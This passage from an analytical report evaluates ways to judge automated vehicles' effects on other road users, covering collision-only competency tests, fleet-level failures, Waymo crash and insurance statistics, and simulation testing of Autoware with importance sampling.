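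### Scoring by collisions rewards too much caution

A test scored only on collisions ignores how hard a vehicle brakes, and it also cannot penalise a vehicle for doing nothing. Liu and colleagues found that Autoware could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. A vehicle that stopped at the entrance and stayed there would pass because it hit nothing, even with twenty cars queuing behind it. A human examiner would probably fail a learner who did the same. Koopman and Widen describe similar behaviour on real roads, including vehicles that stop in their lane because the software cannot determine what to do next.

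The obvious remedy is to score more than collisions. A tester could require the vehicle to complete the roundabout in a reasonable time, and could compare its braking with the least that would have prevented a crash, which the Michigan team already calculates for cut-ins. Shinde and colleagues propose measuring how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to a response. They would compare the vehicle's movements with what a pedestrian, cyclist, car driver or truck driver might expect at that moment, and check the measure in studies with human observers. A vehicle that braked for no visible reason would presumably score badly on this measure.

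All of this seems feasible, and it removes most of the reward for stopping whenever there is doubt. But the pass mark is hard to choose. A simple limit on hard braking would be dangerous, because vehicles sometimes need to brake hard, such as when a child runs into the road. The tester therefore has to score only braking beyond what the situation required. People will disagree about how much was required, especially when the vehicle's sensors had a poor view.

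Mathematical models of safe distance could supply some of the numbers, but they may have been designed for a different purpose. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) criticises some of them for concentrating on what a vehicle must do to avoid being at fault. A vehicle could satisfy such a model and still brake needlessly in front of someone following too closely, because the other driver would be at fault in a collision.

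Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid some kinds of caution, since passengers will not pay for a taxi that sits at a roundabout. This incentive discourages long stops, but it does much less to prevent brief hard braking, which passengers may forgive even though it endangers the driver behind.

### Single encounters hide what a fleet does

A human driving test assesses one driver, but a pass for an ADS in effect covers every vehicle running the same software. A large fleet can cause problems that are hard to see in any one vehicle.

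One reason competence tests fall short is that rare errors add up across a fleet. Suppose a vehicle stops needlessly once every 10,000 miles. A tester who drove it for 1,000 miles would have about a 90% chance of never seeing this happen, but a fleet driving two million miles a week would make about 200 of these stops in that time. More testing would eventually reveal the problem, but a short list of test encounters probably would not.

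Vehicles can also fail together. In August 2023, a long line of Cruise robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach. Koopman and Widen report that the stoppage was attributed to a mobile phone network overloaded by a concert elsewhere. A single vehicle could have passed a test of this failure by coming to a controlled stop when it lost its connection, but when several vehicles did so on the same street, they blocked the road.

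The harm can also be concentrated in one place. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents the San Francisco Fire Department reported, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the district is one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls, which probably explains part of the concentration. No one definitively showed that any of the reported interference injured anyone. Still, people who live in the Tenderloin bear more of the risk, and a track test of one vehicle cannot show where a company will send its fleet.

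A safety case can deal with some of this in advance. UL allows it to cover a team of vehicles and any software outside them that helps control them, such as a route planner in the cloud. A company could therefore estimate how many vehicles would stop, and where, if the phone network failed. The company and its assessor largely decide how much detail is enough.

Koopman and Widen doubt that engineers can analyse every effect on the wider traffic system, because the work usually exceeds their scope and resources. They prefer to set rules for each vehicle, such as avoiding a road where another robotaxi has already got stuck, or leaving the travel lanes when a fire engine is nearby with its siren on, even if the software detects no risk of a collision. A tester could check both rules with very few vehicles, which makes this the most practical way to include fleet effects in a competence test.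 But someone has to think of each rule first, and the rule about stuck vehicles would not have helped much in North Beach if the robotaxis all lost their connection at once.

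## The case for judging by crashes and injuries on the road

A tester can check only for problems that someone has already thought of, but crash records include a cyclist's broken leg even if nobody foresaw how it would happen. People who want to judge automated vehicles by their record argue that injuries are the effect on other road users that matters. A regulator can count injuries and compare them with those in human driving over the same distance. On this view, a robotaxi fleet involved in far fewer injuries should pass, even if its vehicles hesitate at junctions and annoy the people behind them.

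On this view, a regulator who holds back a fleet because of how its vehicles behave around other road users may allow more deaths and injuries. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that releasing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

### Where the crash data come from

Most of the American evidence comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, a crash-reporting order intended mainly for finding defects. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, explain that a company must report a crash if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of it. The original order covered any crash with a death, a trip to hospital, a tow-away, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user. It also covered minor property damage, any physical impact with the automated vehicle, and any incident to which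 the vehicle contributed or allegedly contributed, so a crash between two other road users could qualify. Since June 2025, damage thresholds have excluded many of the most trivial incidents.

The order does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies do not, which makes it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 that someone might reasonably have reported to the police, but the federal data do not show whether that was a lot for the distance its vehicles drove.

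The case for judging by results currently depends almost entirely on data from one company. NHTSA could fix this by requiring every company to report its monthly mileage, as Teoh and colleagues recommend. California already collects mileage from its permit holders.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo's peer-reviewed series began with Kusano and colleagues (2024), who covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than expected from human benchmarks. Kusano and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and separated the results by type of crash. Waymo has since updated the figures using the same methods. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

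Over that distance, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. There were 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three compared with the 58 expected at the benchmark rate. The table shows injury crashes by who was involved and by crash type. The ranges are rough 95% intervals from a Poisson calculation, the usual method for counts of rare events. The calculation treats the human benchmark as exact, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow.

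| Injury crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

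These are very good results, and they answer one of the worries in section 1. If Waymo's vehicles were protecting their passengers at the expense of cyclists or motorcyclists, those groups should do worse than the rest, and they don't. Rear-end crashes are the exception, making up about a sixth of injury crashes in the human benchmark but nearly half of Waymo's.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. Because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It then weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most.

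Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles, since a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the larger number. Using the smaller one would make an average fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

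Teoh and colleagues, funded by IIHS, provide the main independent check. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were not on public roads, were not really crashes or happened during manual driving. They read the company's account of each of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, answering yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

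This check supports Waymo's overall claim but not yet its figures for vulnerable road users. It includes one crash with a pedestrian, one with a motorcyclist and three with cyclists. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the rate for human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human one. Waymo's later data cover more than five times the distance and are much more informative, but Waymo analysed them itself.

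The size of Waymo's improvement over human drivers depends a good deal on the benchmark. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark injury rate for human drivers is about 1.45 times the one Teoh and colleagues calculated, which is what the correction for unreported crashes would produce. In San Francisco it is more than five times as high, at 6.71 per million miles against 1.27. Geography probably explains much of the difference, because Teoh and colleagues used a wide area that includes Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets it uses. Waymo's approach seems fairer, since dense streets are riskier for everybody. But using the lower rate, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would still be about 64%, instead of 90%.

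Both comparisons include drunk, tired and distracted drivers in the human baseline. That baseline is right for asking whether streets have become safer, but it is lenient for a machine that is never drunk. Teoh and colleagues say that beating the human rate does not make a deployment "safe".

### Empty cars and other people's airbags

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people who could be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes above, 31 involved an empty vehicle. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from all companies with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones, and empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of that difference.

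Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also 82% below the benchmark. This is a good answer to the objection that empty cars explain the whole reduction. But the reduction is smaller for crashes in which an airbag deployed only in someone else's vehicle. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo vehicle itself are 95% below the benchmark, at 0.05 per million miles against 1.06. Subtracting these from the totals (0.29 and 1.61) leaves about 0.24 per million miles for Waymo and 0.55 for the benchmark, a reduction of a little over half.

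Part of this is probably mechanical, because front airbags deploy in frontal impacts, so a driver who runs into the back of a robotaxi may set off his own airbag but not the robotaxi's. Even so, the benefit to people in other cars seems smaller than the headline figure. A regulator interested in effects on others should ask for a separate count of injuries to people outside the automated vehicle.

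### Insurance claims

Third-party liability insurance pays people when the policyholder injures them or damages their property. Claims therefore measure harm to others more directly than police reports do, and an injured person has a financial reason to file a claim.

Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) compared insurance claims against Waymo over 3.8 million miles with those against human drivers. They found 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. A later study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety features. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, led this work with Waymo, and Waymo published the later study, so neither study is independent of Waymo.

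The percentages come from small numbers of claims. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* reports nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. If two bodily injury claims are 92% fewer than expected, human drivers would have had about 25. A Poisson interval around two events puts the true reduction between about 71% and 99%, which is still large.

The more serious limitation is that liability claims depend on fault. When a driver runs into the back of a robotaxi, the law usually holds that driver responsible, and the driver's insurer pays. The crash may then produce no claim against Waymo, even if the robotaxi braked needlessly for a plastic bag. Claims data are therefore poor evidence about crashes that robotaxis induce, although they are good evidence about the harm a company is legally responsible for.

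### Rear-end crashes

Teoh and colleagues recorded separately whether the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle and whether it was the main contributor to the crash. Across all companies, 53 rear-end crashes were possibly serious enough for a police report. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in three of these, and the researchers judged it the likely or possible main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, they thought it might have been the main contributor even though it was not the striking vehicle.

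Seven may be too low, because the researchers had to rely on the companies' own accounts, which can mislead. Jang had an AI model read such accounts and decide which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes the recorded damage showed that it was the automated vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only seven, although its instructions were to use only the contact geometry. Human readers may do better, but the same text could mislead them too.

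Jang's main rear-end result uses the recorded damage instead. In rear-end crashes with an evident injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. The ratio is 0.121, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.23. For human drivers as a whole it is 1, since every such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind.

A low ratio could mean that driverless vehicles rarely run into people, or that people run into them unusually often. Mileage figures from Teoh and colleagues help distinguish these explanations for Waymo. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's vehicles rear-ended others 91% less often per mile than human drivers did (ratio 0.09, interval 0.02 to 0.37), and were rear-ended 40% less often (ratio 0.60, interval 0.35 to 1.03). Although the second interval just includes no difference, this is fairly good evidence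 that Waymo's braking does not lead to more rear-end crashes than human driving does. The evidence does not cover Cruise or Zoox, whose braking NHTSA investigated and whose mileage is missing.

The improvement in being hit from behind may be smaller because a careful vehicle can do little about a driver behind it who is looking at his phone. Needless braking may also cancel part of what Waymo gains elsewhere. Jang looked for signs that driving style distorts the rear-end ratio and found that the driverless vehicle was stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, against 65% for human-driven vehicles. He takes this as a sign that driving style does not distort the ratio. The check is weak, because a vehicle that brakes suddenly may well still be moving when the car behind hits it. Settling the question would require records of how hard each vehicle braked, why it braked and how close the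 follower was.

Sideswipes raise a similar problem. In sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, the driverless vehicle was stationary in 65% of cases, against 6% for human-driven vehicles. It may have stopped for a driver who was drifting across, or it may have been standing where others had to squeeze past. The other driver might be at fault in both cases, but the driverless vehicle helped to create the danger only in the second. Waymo's overall sideswipe rate was still 77% below the human one.

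### Harm that leaves no mark on the vehicle

Suppose a robotaxi stops for no reason, and a van driver swerves around it without touching it and hits a cyclist. The original federal order required a report if someone alleged that the robotaxi had contributed to the crash. But Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves such crashes out, because it includes only those in which something hits or is hit by a Waymo vehicle.

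Waymo has a sound reason for excluding crashes in which its vehicle made no contact. Police records do not list vehicles that made no contact, so the human benchmark leaves out these cases, and counting them only for Waymo would be unfair. Human drivers also cause crashes and drive away, often without noticing. But the exclusion means nobody knows whether robotaxis cause such crashes more or less often than people do. Waymo also says its analysis covers the risk of a vehicle stopping unexpectedly, but this is true only when somebody hits the stopped vehicle. Companies could publish a separate count of no-contact crashes, which would be useful even without a benchmark.

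Someone who favours crash counts could reply that forced swerves don't need a separate measure, because if a fleet constantly made people swerve, some of them would hit the robotaxi and the crash rate would rise. This is reasonable, but a small fleet might cause many swerves before one ended in a crash.

The reply does not work for delay, because a robotaxi can hold up an ambulance without a collision, and the crash rate will not include that harm however many more miles are driven. Crashes can also cause obstruction that the rate leaves out. Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 after which the other party's vehicle was. He attributes the difference to fleet operators, who recover any vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Some of those vehicles presumably blocked a traffic lane until the tow truck came.

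A rate per mile also doesn't account for how many miles the fleet adds. If a fleet's injury rate is 82% below the human rate, total injuries rise only if it drives more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaces. That is a comfortable margin if people take a robotaxi instead of driving. If they would otherwise have stayed at home or taken the train, the robotaxi replaces no human driving, and any crash it has adds to the total.

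### How many miles a clean record needs

Waymo has driven enough miles for its injury rates to be statistically meaningful, but a company applying for its first driverless permit has not. California requires 50,000 miles of driving for a light vehicle before driverless testing. If human drivers have 3 crashes per million miles, slightly below the national figure of 3.3 crashed vehicles, an average driver would average 50,000 × 3 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.15 crashes over that distance.

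Under the Poisson model, the chance of having no crash is e^(−0.15), or 86%. A vehicle with ten times the crash rate would average 1.5 crashes over the same distance, and its chance of having none is e^(−1.5), or 22%. The real test is even weaker because a safety driver is in the vehicle during those miles to prevent crashes.

The same model gives an upper bound on the crash rate when a vehicle has had no crashes. If the true rate is *r* crashes per mile, the chance of no crashes in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. After 50,000 miles without a crash, the bound is about 60 crashes per million miles, twenty times the human rate.

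Evidence about deaths takes far longer to gather. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US fatality rate of about 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, and a range of 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. A fleet would need to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than the 2022 rate, or about 273 million to show the same for the lowest rate in the range. One death would raise the first figure to about 354 million, because the upper bound on the fatality rate after one death in *n* miles is roughly 4.7/*n*.

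The national rate is only a rough guide because it includes deaths on all roads. Teoh and colleagues' data provide a closer comparison, with about 2.2 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets in the cities they studied. At that rate, the requirement falls to about 136 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crash in the 50 million miles they examined, but a fleet of average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

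By that measure, 271 million miles without a fatal crash would now be strong evidence. However, Waymo reports fatal crashes together with serious injuries and says it still has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately.

All these calculations assume that the vehicle stays the same, but companies keep changing the software. Waymo pools every release since it began driverless operation, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. Pooling is a sensible way to assess the whole programme, but it can hide a bad update. At the rate in the table, Waymo would expect about three injury rear-end crashes in 10 million miles, which is a few weeks' driving. If an update doubled the rate, Waymo would expect six or seven. But six or more would happen by chance about one time in nine even if the rate had not changed, so Waymo could not be confident from the crash count alone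 that the update had raised it.

Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, using its safety case rather than crash rates, and later uses the road record to check whether that decision was right. A regulator deciding on a permit similarly needs evidence that can be gathered before people get hurt, which is a large part of the appeal of simulation.

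## The case for testing vehicles in simulated traffic

A simulated vehicle can drive the same streets thousands of times, and nobody gets hurt when it crashes. The tester can also rerun the same traffic without the vehicle, which is impossible on a real road. Any difference in how the other drivers fare is then the vehicle's effect on them.

Supporters of simulated traffic hope it will combine the advantages of competence tests and crash records. A simulation gives results before the vehicle is driven on public roads, as a competence test does. It can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, as crash records can, because the simulated traffic keeps producing new situations.

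Liu and colleagues developed a full test of this kind in May 2025 and a two-part version in October 2026. An independent tester would run it and treat the driving system as a black box, so the company would not have to reveal how its software works. The two parts of the 2026 version are the licence-style test from section 1, called the Behavioral Competency Test, and the Driving Intelligence Test, which puts the vehicle in simulated traffic.

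### What behavioural safety means

Both halves are meant to assess behavioural safety, which Liu and colleagues define as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by a vehicle's unsafe responses to, or interactions with, the traffic around it. The definition assumes that the vehicle works properly. If another car cuts in, for example, it assumes that the sensors have detected that car and no part has failed, so the assessment covers only whether the vehicle makes a good decision.

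The definition covers the reactive and interactive behaviour described in section 1. The competency test examines reactive behaviour, while the Driving Intelligence Test is supposed to examine both.

The plastic bag example from section 1 does not fit this definition well. A vehicle that stops needlessly because it mistakes a bag for something solid has a perception problem, so strictly speaking the stop is not a failure of behavioural safety. But a cyclist who swerves to avoid the vehicle is hurt just as badly either way, so a regulator concerned with effects on other people would have no reason to distinguish perception failures from behavioural ones.

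### The competency test, step by step

The cut-in case from section 1 shows in more detail how the competency test works. The team cannot set the speed of a black-box vehicle, so they first measure its speed on an empty road. Autoware, the open-source system they tested, drove at 8.3 metres per second, or about 19 miles an hour.

If the car cutting in is *d* metres ahead and *v* metres per second slower, the automated vehicle must brake at roughly *v*²/(2*d*) to avoid hitting it. With a speed difference of 4 metres per second, the required braking is 0.8 metres per second squared at a gap of 10 metres, 2.7 at 3 metres and 5.3 at 1.5 metres. Liu and colleagues use the recorded braking of human drivers to sort the cases into five levels of risk.

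| Risk level | Braking needed (m/s²) | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 0.27 | Routine |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 | Within the ordinary range |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 | Among the hardest 10% |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 | Among the hardest 1% |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 | Beyond the assumed grip of tyres on a dry road |

The team drops the trivial and infeasible cases and picks 36 from the other three levels, choosing more where the risk is higher. Running each case three times gives 108 runs. A vehicle that collides even once fails the competency being tested, and it must pass every competency to pass the whole test.

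Thirty-six cases cannot cover every possible cut-in. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and that this holds for a narrower range of similar cases when the case passed is hard than when it is easy. On that basis, they aim for 95% confidence that a vehicle that passes every case has the competency.

Autoware's results give a reason to doubt the assumption that the 95% figure depends on. In case 44, where a car turned right in front of it, Autoware hit the car in one run and avoided it in the other two. If a vehicle can both pass and fail the same case, a pass is weaker evidence about nearby cases.

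The 2026 version also grades the vehicle's safety margins in five bands, from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative". One measure uses time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The team works out the shortest time to collision that would have occurred if the vehicle had braked at once, and the shortest if it had waited 1.5 seconds, as a surprised human driver might. It then places the vehicle's actual minimum on a scale where immediate braking scores 0 and delayed braking scores 1:

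score = [ln(immediate) − ln(actual)] ÷ [ln(immediate) − ln(delayed)]

Suppose the lowest time to collision would have been 2 seconds with immediate braking and 1 second with delayed braking. A vehicle whose lowest time to collision was 4 seconds scores (ln 2 − ln 4) ÷ (ln 2 − ln 1) = −1. This counts as ultra-conservative because it is below −0.5.

Liu and colleagues give reasons for grading margins as too small or too large. Near misses can make other people lose confidence and hesitate, and needless caution can lead to rear-end crashes. Grading margins is an improvement on counting collisions alone, but the grades do not affect the result.

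### Simulated drivers who make mistakes

The Driving Intelligence Test sends the vehicle on whole trips through traffic instead of staging one encounter at a time. It was run on a simulated copy of Mcity, a university test track that has six intersections with traffic lights, three roundabouts and a 1,000-foot stretch of main road.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator whose road users respond to one another and to the vehicle under test. If something closes a lane, the drivers behind queue or find another route. The main advantage over a scripted test is that a simulated driver behind the vehicle under test can brake, swerve or crash because of what that vehicle does. Sun and colleagues note that most simulators trained on traffic data are limited to short stretches of driving, such as eight seconds, or to particular regions.

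Simulated drivers in standard models never crash, so the team had to add mistakes. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The team based these mistakes on a study of real crashes, which attributed about 41% to recognition errors, such as inattention, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor control of the car and 7% to sleep.

The team then adjusts how often each kind of mistake happens until the simulated crashes match real ones. In each round, it multiplies the probability of each mistake by a factor between 0.5 and 2, chosen to minimize the total difference between the simulated and recorded frequencies of each crash type, then runs the traffic again.

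After this tuning, the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This match is weaker evidence that the simulation is faithful than Liu and colleagues claim, because, according to the 2025 version, they had tuned the drivers' mistakes on the same records. They also had no real data for checking the simulated traffic's density, speed or waiting times at lights. Those checks matter for effects such as forced braking and delay, which mostly happen in traffic where nobody crashes.

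### Making danger common and correcting for it

At three crashes per million miles, a vehicle as safe as a human driver would go about 333,000 simulated miles between crashes. To save time, the tester makes the other drivers more dangerous and then corrects the result for that change. This statistical method is called importance sampling.

Suppose an automated vehicle is going straight through an intersection where an oncoming driver is waiting to turn left. Suppose also that in natural traffic, one such driver in 10,000 turns across at a dangerous moment, and that the vehicle crashes in one of every five of these cases and never otherwise. The true risk is 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or two crashes per 100,000 encounters. An ordinary simulation would need about a million encounters to produce 20 crashes.

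The tester now makes the dangerous turn happen in one encounter in ten, instead of one in 10,000. A thousand encounters then produce about 100 dangerous turns and 20 crashes. The tester weights each crash by P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the probability of those events in natural traffic and q(x) is their probability in the altered traffic. Here the weight is 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001, so the estimated risk is 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002. This is the correct risk for natural traffic, where producing 20 crashes would take about a million encounters.

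A real trip has many such moments, and its weight is the product of the ratios at every step. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered traffic can still produce everything that causes a crash in natural traffic.

The tester also has to choose which driver to make dangerous. For each manoeuvre a background vehicle could make, Liu and colleagues multiply the probability that a real driver would make it by the chance that it would cause a crash with the tested vehicle. They add up these products for each background vehicle, then make the one with the highest total drive more dangerously while the others drive naturally. Because they don't know how the tested vehicle makes decisions, they use a model of human driving in its place to estimate the chance of a crash.

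In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) alter only one vehicle because importance sampling rapidly loses efficiency as more variables are altered, and because most serious crashes involve few vehicles. They cite federal data showing that crashes of one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries in 2018.

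In the 2025 version, the team multiplies the probability of a dangerous event by 3,000 and caps the result at 0.1 for collisions at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. In the example above, 3,000 × 0.0001 is 0.3, which the cap reduces to 0.1. Sun and colleagues say their simulator estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than would be possible with natural traffic.

### How Autoware did

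Autoware passed six of the 14 competencies. It did worst when a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crosswalk, with a collision in 79% of runs. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, it did not steer away in any of the 153 runs, and 71% of them ended in a collision.

Both versions of the study report six passes, but not the same six. In 2025 Autoware failed the cut-in test, with collisions in 14 of 46 cases. In 2026 it passed the cut-in test in all 36 cases of a new set, but failed the unprotected left turn and the roundabout merge, which it had passed in 2025. The team had changed how it chose cases, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a pass depends a good deal on which cases the tester picks.

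In most of the competencies it passed, Liu and colleagues found that Autoware was too cautious.

| Competency passed | Runs | What Autoware did |
|---|---|---|
| Car cutting in | 108 | Braked at about 2 m/s² on average, almost regardless of how much the case needed |
| Following a car | 120 | Stayed 5.5 to 9.4 seconds behind; the "normal" range is 0.9 to 2.2 |
| Car drifting across from the next lane | 108 | Left an "aggressive" gap in 55 runs |
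| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 150 | In 62 runs, reached the crossing point at least five seconds after the pedestrian had left; in 37 more, had not done so when the run ended |
| Stopped car partly blocking the lane | 252 | Stopped behind it in 168 runs, nearly always more than five metres back |
| Traffic light | 119 | Made the right choice every time, but all 98 stops ended past the line |

Several of these passes would matter to other people. In 25 of the 98 stops at the light, Autoware stopped more than 1.2 metres past the line, far enough to be in a crosswalk laid out at the minimum distance from the line. On a narrow street, a vehicle that stops behind a badly parked van becomes a second obstruction. Drivers behind would also have to put up with the nine-second gap, and some would overtake to fill it.

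The caution in the cut-in test looks less dangerous. Autoware braked at about 2 m/s², which is gentler than the 3 m/s² in section 3's example, where a driver one second behind could stop safely. The caution was mostly braking when little or none was needed, which is annoying but leaves the person behind time to respond.

The cut-in test may also have been easier to pass than it looks. At least 70 of the 108 runs were labelled medium or high risk, which should mean that the vehicle needed to brake at 1.96 m/s² or more. According to the appendix, only two runs required more than 2 m/s². Autoware may already have been slowing when the other car moved, or the two calculations may differ.

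In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 episodes, each one lap of the route, or less if it crashed. It crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes, as section 4 recommends, would still leave its rate far above the human one.

A gap this large shows that the test can identify a very bad driver, but it is little evidence of how the test would judge a good one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. At Autoware's crash rate, 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would produce about 30 crashes, so testers hardly need importance sampling, though they would depend on it completely to test a vehicle with a crash rate near that of human drivers.

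The episodes also exposed faults that nobody was looking for. In a small roundabout, another car edged slightly into Autoware's path, and Autoware planned a new route around it, then froze. The freeze happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed list of test cases would probably have missed it. The team reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

Autoware also kept going when it had the right of way, even if another driver was clearly not going to stop, and this caused several crashes. The crash rate includes these collisions even though the other driver would usually be at fault, which is an advantage over the liability claims in section 4.

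At one intersection, Autoware had a green light to turn left. It predicted that a car approaching on the cross street would drive straight through, although that car faced a red light. Autoware stopped and blocked the southbound traffic. It did not account for traffic lights when predicting what other drivers would do, a limitation already listed in its manual.

### Whether the test measures effects on others

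There was no collision when Autoware blocked the intersection, so the stop did not add to its crash rate. Liu and colleagues say that congestion is outside the scope of their study and call for separate tests of it. They cite the Cruise vehicles that blocked San Francisco intersections as an example of why that matters.

The crash rate may even leave out some of the worst obstructions. The 2025 version excludes episodes in which the simulation or the driving system behaved abnormally, for instance when the vehicle got stuck on the route. This is sensible for estimating a crash rate, because a stuck vehicle adds no miles, but it also means that an episode in which a vehicle freezes in a roundabout is left out of the headline figure.

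Autoware's crash rate covers only crashes that involve Autoware, so it misses some of the crashes that happen behind the vehicle. It includes a crash if a simulated driver runs into the back of Autoware, but not if that driver swerves and hits somebody else. The published results divide Autoware's crashes by type and severity, but do not separately count secondary crashes, meaning those caused by Autoware's own response.

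The appendices, which describe the competency test run by run, contain no such count either. The closest they come is six roundabout runs in which Autoware went ahead of a merging car and then braked almost to a standstill, and the car hit it from behind. Average braking was not a consistent indicator of the problem. By that measure, one of the two cases rated as conservative or ultra-conservative, although all three runs in that case ended in a crash.

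These six runs look like induced crashes, but they are hard to interpret because, according to the 2025 version, the other vehicles in the competency test do not react. The merging car was moving at about 2 metres per second, little more than walking pace, and a real driver at that speed might well have stopped.

The same doubt applies to Autoware's right turns. In 34 of the 36 runs that ended in a collision, Autoware was stationary at the end, short of the point where the two paths crossed. A human driving the other car might have braked or steered around it. Cars that do not react can therefore make a vehicle look worse than it is, as well as hide the trouble it causes.

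Simulated traffic avoids this problem because its drivers react, but the search for dangerous moments makes a driver more dangerous only when that driver might crash into the tested vehicle. In the left-turn example, suppose the vehicle brakes for the turning car and the driver behind it swerves into a cyclist. This crash begins with the dangerous turn, so the altered traffic makes it more common too, and a tester could count it and apply the same weight.

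Suppose instead that the vehicle stops for no reason, with no turning car, and the driver behind swerves into the cyclist. Encounters without a dangerous turn are slightly rarer in the altered traffic (a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.9999), so each such crash gets a weight of about 1.11. The estimate is still unbiased, but the tester has saved no time. The method speeds up the search for harm that follows when other people drive badly, but it does little to find harm that the automated vehicle starts by itself, as happened in many of the Cruise and Zoox cases.

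Testers also use a human driver model in place of the automated vehicle when they search for dangerous situations. The search therefore doesn't make a situation more dangerous if a human driver would be safe in it, even if the automated vehicle is about to do something no human would.

The mathematics of reweighting works for any event in the simulation, including a crash between two other cars, a swerve or a ten-minute queue. A tester could therefore run the same traffic with and without the automated vehicle and compare how often other road users crashed.

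To detect a 10% rise in crashes among the other vehicles, the tester would need roughly 840 crashes in the run without the automated vehicle. At 3 crashes per million vehicle miles, each run would have to cover about 280 million simulated vehicle miles. Counting only the cars near the automated vehicle would make any effect larger and easier to detect, and redirecting the search towards those cars would help more.

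The simulator already has a suitable tool. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a vehicle moving at least 5 metres per second slower has some chance of failing to respond, and may then hit it from behind. A tester could apply this rule to whichever driver is behind the automated vehicle, which would make crashes after needless braking much quicker to find.

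### Whether simulated drivers behave like people

The accuracy of results about the driver behind depends on how accurately that driver is modelled. The 2025 version uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast the gap is closing. The team took settings for the model from studies of real American driving.

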